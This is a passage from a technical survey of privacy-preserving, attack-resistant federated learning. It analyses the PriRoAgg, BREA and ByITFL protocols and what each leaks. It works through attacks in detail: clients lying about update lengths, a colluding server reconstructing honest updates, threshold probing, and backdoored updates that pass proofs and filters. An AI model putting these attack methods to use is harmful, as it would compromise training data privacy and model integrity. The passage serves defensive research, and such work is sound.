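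$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i^2 - \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\right)^2$$

The average cosine similarity seems to require a comparison of every pair, but it doesn't. Let $S=\sum_i u_i$. Multiplying out its squared length gives

$$\lVert S\rVert^2 = \sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}u_i\cdot u_j = N + \sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)$$

The last sum counts each pair twice, so it has $N(N-1)$ terms, and the average similarity is

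$$\frac{\lVert S\rVert^2-N}{N(N-1)}$$

For the unit vectors (1,0), (1,0) and (0,1), their sum $S$ is (2,1) and its squared length is 5. The formula gives $(5-3)/6 = 1/3$. The three pairs have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, which also average 1/3.

Squaring the entries of $S$ takes one multiplication per parameter on readable numbers, which is far less work than comparing every pair of hidden updates. The main drawback is that each client sends two long vectors instead of one.

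### What the sums leave unsolved

Clients can lie about their entries. Suppose nine honest updates have length 1 and a malicious one has length 10. The variance of the lengths is 7.29, but if the malicious client claims a length of 1, the computed variance drops to zero. The server can detect some lies because a sum of updates can't be longer than the total of their lengths. If the honest updates all point the same way and the malicious one is at right angles to them, their sum has length about 13.5, while the claimed lengths total 10. This shows that a client lied, but not which one. A claimed length of 5 would pass this check and still reduce the variance to 1.44.

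To rule out such lies, each client must prove that $u_i$ has length 1 and that $n_i u_i = \Delta_i$, which takes about two multiplications per parameter. Even correct measurements may not reveal an attack, since a stealthy update can have an ordinary length.

The extra sums also reveal more than the sum of updates alone. Suppose every client except two colludes with the server, and the two honest updates are (3,4) and (0,2). After subtracting the colluders' entries, the server has these totals:

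- updates: (3,6)
- unit updates: (0.6,1.8)
- lengths: 7
- squared lengths: 29

Only 5 and 2 add up to 7 and have squares that add up to 29. The server now has two equations for each parameter,

$$\Delta_1+\Delta_2=(3,6), \qquad \frac{\Delta_1}{5}+\frac{\Delta_2}{2}=(0.6,1.8)$$

and solving them gives both updates exactly, though not which client sent which. Ordinary secure aggregation would have revealed only (3,6). With three or more honest clients and a model of realistic size, the equations no longer have a single solution. A safer design would have two non-colluding servers compute $\lVert S\rVert^2$ from shares and reveal that one number instead of the whole vector.

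The server uses the signals only to choose a rule. If it picks the median or Krum, it still needs private filtering to apply that rule. Krum also has a privacy problem that no encryption can solve. It outputs one client's update, so anyone who subtracts the old global model from the new one recovers that update, scaled by the server's learning rate. Multi-Krum is a better choice for a private system because it averages several updates.

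### Leakage through the defence's outputs

A server that sees both the total of all updates and the total of the accepted ones can subtract to find the total of the rejected ones. In the earlier example of secure aggregation, clients A, B and C contributed 5, 7 and 3. If the server uses the full total of 15 to calculate a signal, then rejects C and receives 12, it can work out that C's update was 3. FedStrategist's third signal creates this problem. The server could avoid it by using the length of the previous round's released change instead.

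*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) presented BREA as the first single-server framework to combine secure aggregation with resistance to malicious clients. BREA runs Multi-Krum on secret shares, but the server learns the distance between every pair of updates, which can reveal information about the updates themselves.

Two clients that collude with such a server can read one parameter of every other client's update. One sends all zeros, and the other sends 1 in the chosen parameter and zeros elsewhere. If an honest update is at a squared distance of 25 from the first and 22 from the second, its value in that parameter must be 2, since $22 = 25+1-2\times2$. More colluders can read more parameters. The attack works even if Multi-Krum rejects the colluders' updates, because the server has the distances by then.

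Each pass or rejection reveals only one bit, but the server can combine these bits across rounds. If one hospital fails a filter in 60 of 100 rounds while the others rarely fail, the server learns that the hospital's patients are unusual. Changing the threshold makes each bit more informative. If a hospital's updates stay fairly steady in length, and they pass when the limit is 4 but fail when it is 3, the server knows their length is roughly between 3 and 4.

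Attackers can learn from the same outputs. For example, if ten malicious clients send updates of lengths 1 to 10 and see which ones pass, they can find a length limit to within one unit in a single round. Hiding the decisions, as FLiPD does, makes this harder, and adding noise to released signals limits what they reveal about any one client. But every client receives the new model, so an attacker can always test whether its backdoor survived.

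### PriRoAgg: revealing only totals

Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PriRoAgg*, propose a standard for what a private defence may reveal. They call it aggregated privacy. The designer picks a function $\phi$ to suit the defence, and the server may learn

$$\sum_i\phi(\Delta_i)$$

and nothing else. Ordinary secure aggregation is the case where $\phi(\Delta)=\Delta$. For FedStrategist's signals, $\phi$ would return the four entries described above. The standard forbids revealing distances or rejections, but it doesn't limit how much the totals themselves give away. The example in which the server recovers two honest updates satisfies it.

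PriRoAgg uses one server, which is honest but curious and may collude with up to $T$ clients. A round works as follows.

1. Each client divides its update into $K$ pieces, hides them together with random numbers in a polynomial, and sends every client one point on it. This method, called Lagrange coded computing, makes each share only $1/K$ as long as the update.
2. The client also sends shares of a proof that it calculated $\phi$ correctly. The proof represents all the multiplications as one equation between polynomials. The other clients test the equation at a random point, where a false one would almost certainly fail.
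3. Each client adds up the shares it holds and sends the totals to the server.
4. The server reconstructs $\sum_i\phi(\Delta_i)$ and applies the defence. If it has caught any cheats, it first repeats the previous step without them.

The server learns whose proof failed, which is different from learning whose update exceeded a length limit. An honest client's proof of correct calculation should always pass, even if unusual data pushes its update over the limit.

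Hou and colleagues built two versions of PriRoAgg. The first defends against backdoors with robust learning rate, so the server learns the sum of the updates and how many clients would raise each parameter. The second defends against attacks on accuracy by weighting each update by the inverse of its length, so the server learns $\sum_i 1/n_i$ and $\sum_i\Delta_i/n_i$. The second sum is $S$ from the cosine formula, so PriRoAgg already computes, with proofs, what FedStrategist would need for its similarity signal.

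With 40 clients, Hou and colleagues set $T=12$ and $K=27$, so each client sends 40 shares that together are about 1.5 times as long as its update, plus the proof. The large $K$ keeps communication modest, but reconstruction then requires 39 correct shares out of 40. The server could detect a single false share but not tell who sent it, and two malicious clients could coordinate false shares that change the total unnoticed. Checking the shares against the clients' commitments might prevent this, but the protocol relies on error correction here. Correcting 12 false shares would require $K$ to be at most 4, so each client would have to send at least ten times the length of its update.

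The default timing test used 10 clients and only 1,000 parameters, so it says little about a model with millions.

### PriRoAgg's results on backdoors

Hou and colleagues compared PriRoAgg with EIFFeL and RoFL, two systems in which clients prove that their hidden updates stay within a limit. In these tests, EIFFeL limited the length of the update and RoFL limited its largest parameter. The first three columns show attack success, and the last shows main-task accuracy under IBA, the attack that optimises its trigger.

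| Defence | Fixed trigger, Fashion-MNIST | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | IBA, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.0% | 61.9% | 79.4% |
| EIFFeL | 100% | 38.9% | 27.5% | 78.0% |
| RoFL | 100% | 42.7% | 25.4% | 59.2% |
| PriRoAgg | 0.0% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 78.9% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor worked every time even though the malicious updates stayed within the limits. A valid proof shows only that an update is short enough, so harmful updates can still pass.

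PriRoAgg's own results need more caution. The formula in the paper keeps a parameter's direction if the larger camp of clients has at least $T+1$ members. With 40 clients and $T=12$, the larger camp always has at least 20, so the rule as written never reverses a direction and is the same as plain averaging. The reported results clearly differ from plain averaging, so the code presumably uses the original rule, which is based on the margin between the camps.

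The tests also used IID data, where honest clients' updates mostly point in the same direction. In BackFed, robust learning rate greatly reduced accuracy on non-IID data, and there is no reason to expect better accuracy when the rule is computed privately.

Some rival defences may have done poorly partly because of how the experiments were set up. Multi-Krum, the aggregation rule BREA uses, reached only 13.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when malicious clients added random noise to their updates, even though it was designed to remove such obvious outliers.

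### ByITFL: a server that learns only the result

ByITFL reveals less than PriRoAgg. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2024) introduces it as a private version of FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with the server's own. ByITFL's privacy holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

1. The server sends its own update to all clients. Everyone scales their updates to length 1.
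2. Each client splits its update into shares for all the other clients.
3. The clients calculate the squared length of every update from the shares, and the server checks that it is close to 1.
4. The clients use the shares to calculate a trust score for each update, the total of the scores $\Sigma_1$, and the total of the updates weighted by their scores $\Sigma_2$. They multiply both totals by the same secret random number $\lambda$.
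5. The server reconstructs $\lambda\Sigma_1$ and $\lambda\Sigma_2$ and divides the second by the first. The factor $\lambda$ cancels, which leaves the weighted average.

PRoVeFL also hides values by multiplying them by a common factor, but its servers see many separate values, and the ratios between them reveal the updates. In ByITFL, the server can calculate only the ratio it is supposed to learn.

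Multiplying shares takes extra care. Suppose one client hides 3 in the line $3+2z$ and another hides 5 in the line $5+z$, where the second number in each is random. The shares of the product lie on the curve

$$(3+2z)(5+z)=15+13z+2z^2$$

The server should learn only 15, but reconstructing the curve also gives it the extra coefficients, 13 and 2, which depend on the secrets and the random numbers. BREA leaks information this way. In a step called re-randomisation, ByITFL's clients replace the extra coefficients with fresh random numbers before sending anything to the server.

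Because of this step, the data each ByITFL client sends grows with the cube of the number of clients. Going from 10 clients to 40 therefore increases it at least 64-fold if the updates are divided into the same number of pieces. In BREA, the same change increases the data each client sends about fourfold when the model is large.

### How many clients perfect privacy needs

FLTrust gives no weight to a client whose update points away from the server's. That requires a comparison, which is hard to do on shares, so ByITFL uses a polynomial that has roughly the same shape. In Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, its degree falls from 6 to 3. A lower degree helps because the number of clients $n$ must satisfy

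$$n \ge 2b+(\tau+2)(m+t-1)+e+1$$

Here $b$ is the number of malicious clients, $\tau$ is the polynomial's degree, $m$ is the number of pieces in each update, $t$ is the number of clients that may pool what they see, and $e$ is the number of dropouts.

The 2025 tests used 40 clients, ten of them malicious. With no dropouts, the formula guarantees privacy against at most three colluding clients. But all ten malicious clients could also pool their shares, and protecting the honest clients from them would take 71 clients. The 2024 tests made 20 of 40 clients malicious, which the protocol can't handle at any level of privacy. Those tests measured how well the approximate rule resists attacks and did not check whether the protocol could run under them.

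A second scheme, LoByITFL, needs far less communication and allows up to 29 colluding clients in the 40-client setting. It relies on a trusted third party, whose role Xia and colleagues describe as one-time because it only hands out random numbers before training starts. Clients have to trust it long after that, because in every round each client broadcasts its update minus a random vector that the third party generated. If the third party kept those vectors, it could add them back and read every update.

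The preparation also involves a lot of data. With 40 clients and a million parameters, the basic version gives each client about 200 million random numbers for every round of training. The arithmetic in the main tests would need about 137 bits per number at that size, or roughly 3.5 GB per client per round. Dividing each update into 20 pieces would reduce this to less than 0.2 GB, but the scheme could then tolerate only about ten colluding clients.

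### Three separate guarantees

A combined system can offer confidentiality of updates, correct execution of the rule and resistance to backdoors. ByITFL and LoByITFL are proven to provide the first two under the conditions above, but they fail to resist backdoors. Xia and colleagues tested their rule against an attack that scales up backdoored updates. On IID CIFAR-10 data, the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.0% under ordinary FLTrust. Main-task accuracy was 68.4%, slightly above the 65.9% of a model trained without an attack.

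A backdoor can get through even when the privacy protection and the computation work as intended. Confidentiality limits what the server and other clients learn, and correct execution ensures that the aggregation rule is followed, even if the rule gives a malicious update a high weight. Xia and colleagues define resilience to malicious clients as convergence to a good model, and a backdoored model that does well on ordinary data can meet that definition. They acknowledge that similarity scores are known to be vulnerable to backdoors.

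| Scheme | What the server learns | What limits correct execution | Backdoor success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriRoAgg with robust learning rate | Sum of updates, sign counts and failed proofs | Too few spare shares at the tested settings | 12.4% to 13.1% |
| ByITFL | Weighted average | Needs many more clients than attackers | 95.2% |
| LoByITFL | Weighted average | Depends on a trusted third party | 95.2%, since it uses the same rule |

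Making a rule private can also change how well it works. Against an attack designed to defeat Krum, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 17.8% with the degree-3 rule as published. Most of the loss came from a final step that rescales the average to the length of the server's update and reverses it if it points the other way. Without that step, accuracy was 62.7%, the figure given in the main results. Evidence about the original FLTrust therefore may not hold for a private approximation of it.

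ByITFL also gives attackers information that FLTrust does not, because the server sends its reference update to every client. A malicious client could wait for the reference and then build an update that closely matches it. With hypothetical similarities of 0.9 for that update and 0.3 for a typical honest update on non-IID data, the degree-3 polynomial would give the malicious update about seven times as much weight as the honest one, compared with three times under FLTrust's formula. The server could prevent this by collecting every client's shares before it publishes the reference.

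The first two guarantees can still make backdoors harder to plant. Fenaux and colleagues' attacks on Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics all use the honest updates, which confidentiality hides from the attacker. The attacker would have to estimate them from its own data and from changes in the global model. Those changes show roughly where the honest updates are centred but not how widely they spread, so the attacker would find it harder to place a malicious update just inside the filter's limit. Confidentiality doesn't hinder an attack that needs only a published clipping bound.

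Guaranteeing correct execution protects the defence from a malicious server. Kasyap and colleagues point out that such a server can drop honest clients' updates, change the weights, or favour the updates of clients it colludes with. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious. FLAME requires an honest majority, which it has with seven honest clients, but if the server drops four of their updates, only three honest updates remain against three malicious ones and the majority is lost. Requiring the server to prove that it ran the rule on all ten committed updates would expose this.
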